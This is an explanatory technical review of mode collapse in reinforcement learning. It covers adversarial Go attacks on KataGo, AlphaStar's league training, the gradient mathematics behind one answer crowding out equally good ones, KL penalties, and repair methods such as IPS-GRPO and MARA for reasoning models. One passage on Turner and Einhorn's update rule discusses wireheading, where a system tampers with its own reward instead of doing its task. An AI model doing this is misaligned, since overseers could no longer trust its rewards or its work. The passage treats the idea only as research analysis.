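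Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that the weakness can arise without self-play. They trained two networks for full-size Go on a million games between strong human players. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the attack probability was 70.44% for the purely convolutional network and 23.91% for the one that also contained transformer blocks. Human experts presumably build few such rings either, so a network trained on their games would have the same gap in its training data. The difference between the networks suggests that architecture also matters to some extent. But the test used a fixed set of games, and the earlier defences also did well against fixed attacks.

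In the nine-round experiment, each side could still beat all of its opponents from earlier rounds, so neither was losing earlier skills. This does not fit well with endless cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The evidence therefore favours an evaluation error that survived because training rarely tested it. The connection with mode collapse is indirect. Luring an opponent into building a ring is normally a bad way to play Go, so self-play does not encourage it. As KataGo improves, its own games are unlikely to contain the positions that would correct the error. A self-improvement loop can thus preserve a flaw while almost every measure of performance rises.

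### Keeping past and specialist opponents

One remedy is to train against a population of opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general method of this kind, plays all the strategies found so far against one another, calculates the best mixture of them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, PSRO adds paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play only paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. The best mixture of all three is one third each, and no new strategy can beat it on average.

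AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, used a related method on a very large scale. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a "league" that regularly saved frozen copies of its players and kept them as opponents, much as some self-modifying systems keep archives of past programs. It had three kinds of player:

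- Main agents were the players meant for final use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and past exploiters, where there were any.
- Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents. They did not need to be good against anyone else.
- League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

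Main exploiters went back to their starting point, a network trained on human games, each time they added a copy to the league. League exploiters did so a quarter of the time. These resets encouraged them to find new strategies.

The league chose past opponents mainly by difficulty. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is (1 − x)ᵖ, where p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. A rare strategy that beats the agent therefore appears in many of its training games. In an equal mixture of hundreds of players, the agent could ignore that strategy with little effect on its overall win rate.

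Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. Elo is a rating of playing strength:

| Choice of opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

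An agent trained with self-play alone was almost as strong by Elo as one trained with the combined method, but it lost more often than it won against at least one of its own earlier versions.

Adding exploiters improved both strength and robustness. The main agents' Elo rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. By the paper's rating formula, a player rated 1,824 should beat one rated 1,540 in about 76% of games. With the same two additions, the score for a whole league playing its best mixture of players rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

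Human games were just as important for keeping strategies varied. All the players started from a network trained on 971,000 recorded games, and a KL penalty discouraged them from moving too far from it. The main agents also received rewards for following strategies sampled from human play. In the smaller setting, training without any human data reached an Elo of 149. Starting from the human-trained network raised this to 1,020, adding the KL penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy rewards raised it to 1,540.

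The full system trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and produced almost 900 players. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) put the price of this much cloud computing at over $3 million. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official online service. They played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study AlphaStar for weaknesses.

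*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, cites published games in which top players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with gun towers built near the opponent's base. When the researchers rebuilt AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agents, perhaps because free exploration rarely finds a weakness in an already strong player. They improved the results by assigning some exploiters particular strategies, including ones the main agent had hardly explored.

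A league does not guarantee variety. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reproduced AlphaStar's design with one main agent and four exploiters, and found that the range of strategies in the whole league was severely limited. Results within a league can also be misleading. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of training agents for a card game. The agents that trained most often against fixed opponents, instead of saved copies of themselves, did best against all four outside opponents (a random player, a program with hand-written rules and two language models) but finished near the bottom in the playoff among the trained agents.

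## Why maximising reward favours one answer among several good ones

Mode collapse can occur without an opponent. A language model trained on ordinary rewards can come to favour one of several equally good answers, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. A problem with three possible answers is enough to show the effect.

### Two right answers and a wrong one

Suppose a model can answer a question in only three ways. Answers A and B are correct and each earn a reward of 1. Answer C is wrong and earns 0. The model starts with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

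A softmax policy keeps an adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, for each answer i, and turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The expected reward J is the average reward per attempt, Σₖ pₖrₖ, which here is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising zᵢ slightly increases pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

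dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − J)

where t is training time. The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much better an answer scores than the model's average. The factor pᵢ appears because training can reward an answer only when the model gives it.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.10 |
| B (correct) | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
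| C (wrong) | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

The logarithm of p_A/p_B is z_A − z_B, so it changes at the rate

(p_A − p_B)(1 − J) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

per unit of time. A pulls ahead of B although both are equally good, simply because the model already gives A more often. At first both gain probability at C's expense, but later A also takes probability from B.

### How quickly the common answer pulls ahead

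Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this result. For any two outcomes i and j with advantages aᵢ and aⱼ, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ. In their account, an outcome with a slight lead gets larger updates, so its lead over the others grows exponentially. They call collapse a "structural" consequence of maximising expected reward and say that better exploration can only delay it.

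The formula is correct, but exponential growth does not follow from it. It would require the advantage to stay roughly constant. In the example, the advantage of both correct answers is 1 − J, which is the error rate, and training drives it towards zero. Solving the equations numerically gives:

| Training time | A | B | C (wrong) | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.67 |
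| 10 | 65.0% | 29.3% | 5.7% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 81.2% | 18.2% | 0.6% | 4.47 |
| 1,000 | 92.4% | 7.5% | 0.06% | 12.3 |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.005% | 37.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.00005% | 377 |

If the log-ratio had kept growing at 0.04, A would have been 91 times as common as B by time 100. Its growth slows because, once A dominates, the error rate is close to 1/(2t) and the log-ratio grows at almost exactly that rate. The log-ratio therefore grows like half the logarithm of t, and the ratio itself grows like √t, so t must increase about a hundredfold for the ratio to increase tenfold.

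The model still collapses eventually, because the ratio has no upper limit. But by time 100 it already answers correctly 99.4% of the time, and B still has 18% of the probability. B loses most of its probability during later training, which hardly improves accuracy.

In a similar test with three correct outputs, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that almost all the probability ended up on the output that was most likely at the start. That test used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models and the basis of Flow-GRPO. GRPO divides the advantages within each group of attempts by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups, this makes the three probabilities in the example above pass through the same values, only faster, and the ratio eventually grows in proportion to time rather than to the square root of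 time.

### A different update leaves the ratio alone

The result also depends on how training measures the size of a step. A natural-gradient update measures it by the change in the probabilities, not in the logits, which removes the factor pᵢ:

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − J

The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ. With equal rewards this rate is zero, so A and B stay at 5 to 3 while C disappears. With unequal rewards the ratio grows exponentially. Sinha and colleagues describe this case in their abstract, where they write that the log-ratio of two answers changes "linearly in their reward difference", but their theorem is about the ordinary gradient.

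However, the ratio stays fixed only on average. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes natural-gradient training on simple choices as a steady movement towards the best action plus random movement from sampling. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), the update divides the sampled action's reward by that action's probability. A sample of A therefore raises A's logit by 2 units, and a sample of B raises B's by 3.3. B is sampled less often, so the two logits rise equally on average, but nothing restores the ratio after an unlucky run of samples. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO as neutral between correct answers in this way, and concludes that the random drift continues until one or a few of them dominate.

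A real language model fits neither calculation exactly. The same weights produce all its answers, so an update that favours A can also make B more or less likely. Still, the calculations show that B can become less likely even when it earns the same reward as A, because the ordinary gradient favours A and the natural gradient makes the outcome random.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers often add a KL penalty for departing from the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

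J − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. This objective has a single best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward of answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

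The ratio in the trained model is therefore the old ratio multiplied by a factor that depends on the gap in reward. If the starting model in the example is also the reference, the best policies are:

| β | A | B | C (wrong) | A ÷ B if B earned 0.99 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2% | 34.3% | 8.4% | 1.68 |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.001% | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 62.5% | 37.5% | about 0 | 4.53 |
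| 0.001 | 62.5% | 37.5% | about 0 | 36,700 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio formula to identify two ways in which the objective favours narrow output. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Second, when two answers earn equal rewards, any imbalance between them in the reference model remains. If the reference model gives one correct answer a thousand times as often as another, so does the model that maximises the objective, whatever the value of β.

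In a self-improvement loop, the first effect can build up even with a stronger penalty, because the exponents add if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. With a reward gap of 0.01, ten rounds at β = 0.01 give the same factor of 22,000 as one round at β = 0.001.

The second effect is less clearly a form of collapse. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls it "diversity collapse" because correct answers gain probability in proportion to what they had before. In the example, A gains 12.5 percentage points and B gains 7.5, but the ratio of their probabilities stays at 5 to 3. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, regards this result as the natural goal of training and calls it the filtered model, because it is the reference model with every wrong answer removed. Of all policies that are always correct,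 it is the closest to the reference model. Without a penalty, the objective gives the same perfect score to a policy that always answers A and one that keeps both answers.

Whether the filtered model is varied enough depends on its use. Users get roughly the same variety of correct answers as they would from the original model. But a method that was very rare among the original model's correct answers stays just as rare, so a self-improvement loop may never sample it.

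*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) cites the same optimum as proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but they can be too small to offer much protection. In the bottom row of the table, B's probability would be about 1 in 36,700.

The penalty is also often very weak. A lecture accompanying the RLHF Book, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, notes that developers now usually choose a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. Dymetman shows that β could be much larger. For a model that starts at 10% accuracy, the best policy reaches 90% accuracy even with a β of 0.23.

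### Training can miss the optimum

The optimum assumes a perfectly flexible model and perfect training. GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment ended with less variety than the formula allows. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer if it was in the right format. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers. It was usually 1, which the original model preferred, but some runs ended on 2. The formula cannot explain those runs, because at the optimum 1 always stays more likely than 2. Random drift during training is a likely cause.

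Another reason, according to Dymetman, is that the model may be unable to represent the filtered model. He tested this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols match, so nine sequences are correct. His model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third symbol could not depend directly on the first. The easiest way for it to produce correct sequences was to repeat one symbol.

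| β | What the trained model produced |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of attempts, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model would have given 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that this model abandoned. With a weak penalty, even a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, and the most accurate policy the model could reach was to repeat itself. Dymetman argues that language models face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They can easily memorise one correct text, but to keep every correct text in its original proportion they must coordinate probabilities at every token.

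Dymetman made the model more flexible by letting it see both earlier symbols. It could then represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when the penalty was weak, because the push towards accuracy early in training led it to a narrow policy first. Starting with a stronger penalty and then weakening it greatly reduced the collapse.

### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's output, so dropping an answer that the reference model gives adds fairly little to the penalty. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's output and becomes very large if the trained model almost never gives one of the reference model's answers. Textbooks therefore describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering", which suggests switching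 to the forward KL.

GX-Chen and colleagues show why this does not work as expected. The textbook rule applies to fitting a restricted model to a fixed target, such as one bell curve to data with two peaks. The reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and the forward KL stretches it over both. A sufficiently flexible model can match both peaks under either measure. In reinforcement learning, moreover, changing the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

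π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have the same reward, their denominators are equal and the ratio is again the reference model's. A and B stay at 5 to 3.

The forward penalty reduces the effect of unequal rewards. If two answers are equally common in the reference model, a reward gap of 0.01 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer about 20 times as likely as the other, instead of 22,000 times.

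Forward KL can also serve as the main objective, rather than as a penalty added to the reward. This trains the model directly towards the filtered model and does encourage coverage. In Dymetman's test, though, the restricted model closest to the filtered model by this measure was correct in only 39% of attempts, up from 35% at the start. The trade-off between coverage and accuracy should be milder for a larger model. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained models with other divergences that keep comparing the model with the initial one, and report improvements in both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. The choice of divergence can therefore matter in practice, even though reversing the penalty does not make equally good answers equally likely.

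An entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out probabilities, would make A and B equally likely if it replaced the KL penalty. The best policy would then be proportional to exp(R(y)/η), where η is the strength of the bonus. So Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse independent of entropy bonuses. But the bonus also makes every wrong answer more likely. With two correct answers, a million wrong ones and η = 0.1, the best policy would be correct in only about 4% of attempts.

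### Rewarding the same action without limit

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, give a different reason why the update rule may contribute to mode collapse. They argue that common algorithms can keep reinforcing an action long after they have learned its reward.

In one example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each reward with a running estimate of the model's average reward. Here the estimate starts at 0. After each attempt, the update adds the reward minus the estimate to the chosen word's logit, and the estimate then becomes that reward.

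1. The model writes "wedding". The reward is 1 above the estimate, so the word's probability rises from 50% to 73%. The estimate becomes 1.
2. The model writes "party". The reward is now 0.5 below the estimate, so "wedding" rises to 82%. The estimate falls to 0.5.
3. The model writes "wedding" again. The same reward of 1 now looks 0.5 better than expected, and "wedding" rises to 88%.

As long as the model occasionally writes "party", this continues and the logit for "wedding" grows without limit.

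Turner and Einhorn's alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares the reward with a separate estimate for the chosen action. After the first "wedding", the estimate for that word is 1, the same as its reward, so choosing it again changes nothing. "Party" receives a single increase of 0.5. The probabilities settle at 62% for "wedding" and 38% for "party".

In this simple setting, ACTDE adds each action's reward to its starting logit once, so the final policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)), where π₀ is the starting policy. This is the KL optimum with β = 1 and the starting model as reference. In the earlier example, it would keep the ratio of A's probability to B's at 5 to 3 and give the wrong answer a probability of 8.4%.

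Turner and Einhorn also apply ACTDE to wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward instead of doing its task. In their example, eating pizza earns a reward of 10, wireheading earns 100, and the system starts out wireheading 99% of the time. Under PPO, it would approach wireheading 100% of the time. They put the result under ACTDE at 99.98% wireheading and 0.02% pizza, and stress that the preference for wireheading remains finite. But their rule makes probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward, which gives pizza a chance of about 1 in 10³⁹, so the limit on reinforcement makes no practical difference when the reward gap is this large.

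Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- The moving estimate may not be the cause. One commenter argued that the true advantage does not oscillate, and that the real problem is updating greedily on limited experience. Turner replied that ACTDE settles down even with the same fast-moving estimates. The three-answer calculation supports the commenter in part, since A pulls ahead of B there even though the advantages are exact.
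- Collapse is sometimes desirable. Another commenter imagined a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box and −10 for possibly injuring a colleague. Starting from even odds, ACTDE would settle on the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices.
- KL and entropy penalties already limit collapse, and their optimal policies are easier to analyse.

The experiment was also inconclusive. Einhorn trained a very small language model to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with payoffs that made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. PPO immediately learned to alternate. ACTDE at first alternated with high probability, then drifted slowly towards a mixed strategy. Results varied between runs, and Turner and Einhorn suspected that ACTDE was moving towards choosing each option with equal probability, which would mean that it was unlearning a good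 strategy. A planned comparison on text adventure games failed because the models could not learn to play. Turner later added that he thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when writing the post.

### Paying more for rare answers

Sinha and colleagues' repair, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. This cancels the factor pᵢ, and the update becomes

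dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ

In the example, the rewards add up to 2, so A's logit does not change at first, while B's rises at a rate of 0.4 and C's falls at the same rate. B catches up with A, and the two settle at 50% each. In general, each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. This suits rewards of 0 and 1 better than graded ones, because an answer with a reward of 0.5 would still appear half as often as one with a reward of 1.

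The method, IPS-GRPO, estimates probabilities by counting outcomes within each group of attempts. If A appears eight times in 16 attempts and B appears five times, each A receives a reward of 2 and each B receives 3.2. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extreme rewards.

Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of all valid solutions that it found:

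| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit given inputs and outputs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the result on causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability limit. All 15 beat GRPO, scoring between 17.6% and 43.9%. At the same probability limit, groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%, so the method seems sensitive to its settings. It also needs outcomes that software can recognise and count, and it does not work directly with versions of PPO that learn a separate value estimate.

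GX-Chen and colleagues' repair, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the KL optimum itself becomes even. Among the sampled answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, it picks the one most common in the reference model as an anchor, z. Every answer y above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

With β = 0.1 in the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B receives 1 + 0.1 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 1.05. This bonus cancels the effect of B's lower probability in the reference model, so the best policy gives A and B equal probability. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

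When the task was to choose 1 or 2, the model learned in many MARA runs to give both numbers about equally often while keeping the correct format. The results on open-ended questions were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to score well with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test question. The average number of clearly different answers was 4.0 for the original model, 4.0 after GRPO, 4.1 after MARA with a reverse KL penalty, and 4.6 after MARA with a forward one. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the increase to 4.6 is noticeable. MARA also scored higher than GRPO with a separate reward model, but its answers varied less in meaning than the original model's, by one measure.

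Both groups also tested their repairs on models that design drug molecules, counting the distinct molecules that scored above a threshold. The comparison was with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method:

| Repair | Task | Threshold | REINVENT | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | Any synthesis route | 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| MARA | One type of reaction only | 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 |
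| Inverse probability scaling | Any synthesis route | 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Inverse probability scaling | One type of reaction only | 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |

These figures cannot show which repair is better, because the two groups used different target proteins and scoring formulas. Sinha and colleagues also allowed half as many evaluations on the restricted task as the other group did. MARA found more molecules than REINVENT, but about the same number of structurally distinct groups.

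Neither repair protects every kind of variety. MARA equalises probability across complete texts, so a method that can be written in a thousand ways would get more probability than one that can be written in ten. Inverse probability scaling equalises probability across whatever the developer counts as outcomes. If the outcome is the final answer to a mathematics problem with only one correct answer, the scaling does nothing to preserve different proofs.

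Sinha and colleagues observed this in a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO, even with an entropy bonus, ended up almost always going to the destination with more paths. A policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept visiting both, but settled on a few of the paths to each.

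## Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. This training usually makes the model's answers more accurate but less varied. Researchers disagree about whether the gain in accuracy requires the loss of variety, and about whether that loss limits what the model can learn later.

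### One step of GRPO

The usual algorithm is GRPO, and one step of it works like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. Software gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

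If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts, so GRPO limits how far a batch can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

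min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and ε is commonly 0.2. Once a token from a correct attempt has become 20% more likely, it stops contributing to the update. The limit is proportional, so a token with a probability of 1% can reach only 1.2% before this happens, while a token at 80% can reach 96%.

### Entropy falls early in training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families with GRPO and two other algorithms, without a KL penalty. Token entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run. By then the models had also made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The researchers fitted the relation

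R = −a eᴴ + b

where R is the score on test problems, H is the token entropy, and a and b are constants for each model. With H measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), eᴴ is the effective number of choices for the next token. The score therefore rises in proportion as the number of choices shrinks, and it reaches its ceiling of b − a when only one choice is left. Constants fitted to the first 36 updates predicted the scores over the next 200 to within about 1%. Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance and stop improving when the entropy runs out.

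The fit alone is weak evidence for that conclusion. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth formula will fit the relationship between them whether or not one causes the other to change. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a relation of the same form, but only by assuming a particular learning-rate schedule and a final model that receives perfect reward.

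The same researchers also explain why entropy falls. Over a small update, the entropy of the next token changes by about

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where p is the probability of each possible token and Δz is the change in its logit. Entropy falls when the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones. In the earlier example of two right answers and a wrong one, the probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, and the logits changed at rates of +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The covariance is +0.032, so entropy falls by 0.032 nats per unit of training time. It would rise if a rare token did unexpectedly well or a common one did badly, but in Cui and colleagues' runs the covariance stayed mostly positive.

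Tests of this explanation have given different results. Yu and colleagues found that the formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints and accounted for 94% of the variation in its size. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found only weak correlations. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues measured how the logits had actually changed, which is possible only after an update, while Jin and colleagues used the advantages instead. Advantages determine the change in logits only under a simplified update, and in a real model every token shares its weights with all the others, so advantages alone do not reliably predict a fall in entropy.

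Jin and colleagues did find a simpler pattern, in which reinforcing successes narrows a model's output and penalising failures widens it. A model trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantages ended with an entropy of 0.015, while one trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages ended at 0.88.

### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute about what this training adds. It compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 at three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B, with their trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from school word problems to AIME, a difficult American competition. It also tested programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them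 as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. If so, a self-improvement loop built on this training could never solve problems that the first model didn't already solve occasionally.

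Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a case that goes against this conclusion in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 742 puzzles of one type. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at every test puzzle. Training with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward did not improve it, because when every attempt in a group fails, none is above average, so there is none to reinforce.

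The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. After this warm-up the model solved under 1% of puzzles, but that was enough for it to learn from the pass-or-fail reward. They switched back to that reward, and little changed for about 450 steps. Then success rose abruptly, and the trained model reached 100% on the test puzzles.

The base model failed in all of its attempts at the 100 test puzzles, at least 12,800 in total. Its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%, so the experiment cannot prove that the base model was unable to solve the puzzles. But it does show that training can produce solutions to problems that the base model failed to solve in 128 attempts, provided that the evaluator can recognise partial progress.

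*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain why both sides have evidence. After ordinary training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. It also became unable to solve some problems it used to solve, and later lost the ability to solve some of the new ones. Pass@256 measures only the net change, so it can fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems.

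In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which of a trained model's token choices produce its gain in accuracy. They generated each answer with a base model, Qwen3-4B, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model itself scored 19.3%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of its gain.

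Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, was enough to produce 35% of the gain. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it rechecks something, but forcing that word at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit seems to depend on which change is made and when.

A separate run with more attempts gave these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
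| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base with about 4% of tokens from the trained model | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The combination solved more problems than the trained model at k = 256, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points for the difference. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. At least for this model, then, training's narrowing can mostly be avoided while keeping most of the accuracy. The method runs two models for every token, so it is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a remedy.

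### Solutions lost at the first step

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, which makes lost ones hard to count. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Software can list every solution, so the researchers could measure how many of them a model finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested a public series of GRPO checkpoints on a slightly different set of puzzles:

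| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Variety rose at first in the PPO run, while the model was learning to write answers in a valid format, and then fell by two thirds. It fell even on puzzles that the model could still solve. On 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions found dropped from 56.4% to 28.6%.

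A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or because the model can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li distinguished these cases by measuring the probability of each token in a known solution early and late in training. Under PPO, the log-probability of tokens up to the first arithmetic operation fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, making them about 90 times less likely on average. After that operation, the average fell by only 0.28 nats per token, making those tokens about 1.3 times less likely.

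They then supplied the start of a solution, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and left the rest to the model. At step 275, this raised the rate of valid solutions with that start from 1.8% to 21.2%. The step-50 model reached only 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at finishing solutions while trying a narrower range of starts. For 28 starts that had disappeared from 320 attempts without this help, the late model still finished 52.9% of attempts when given the first number and operation.

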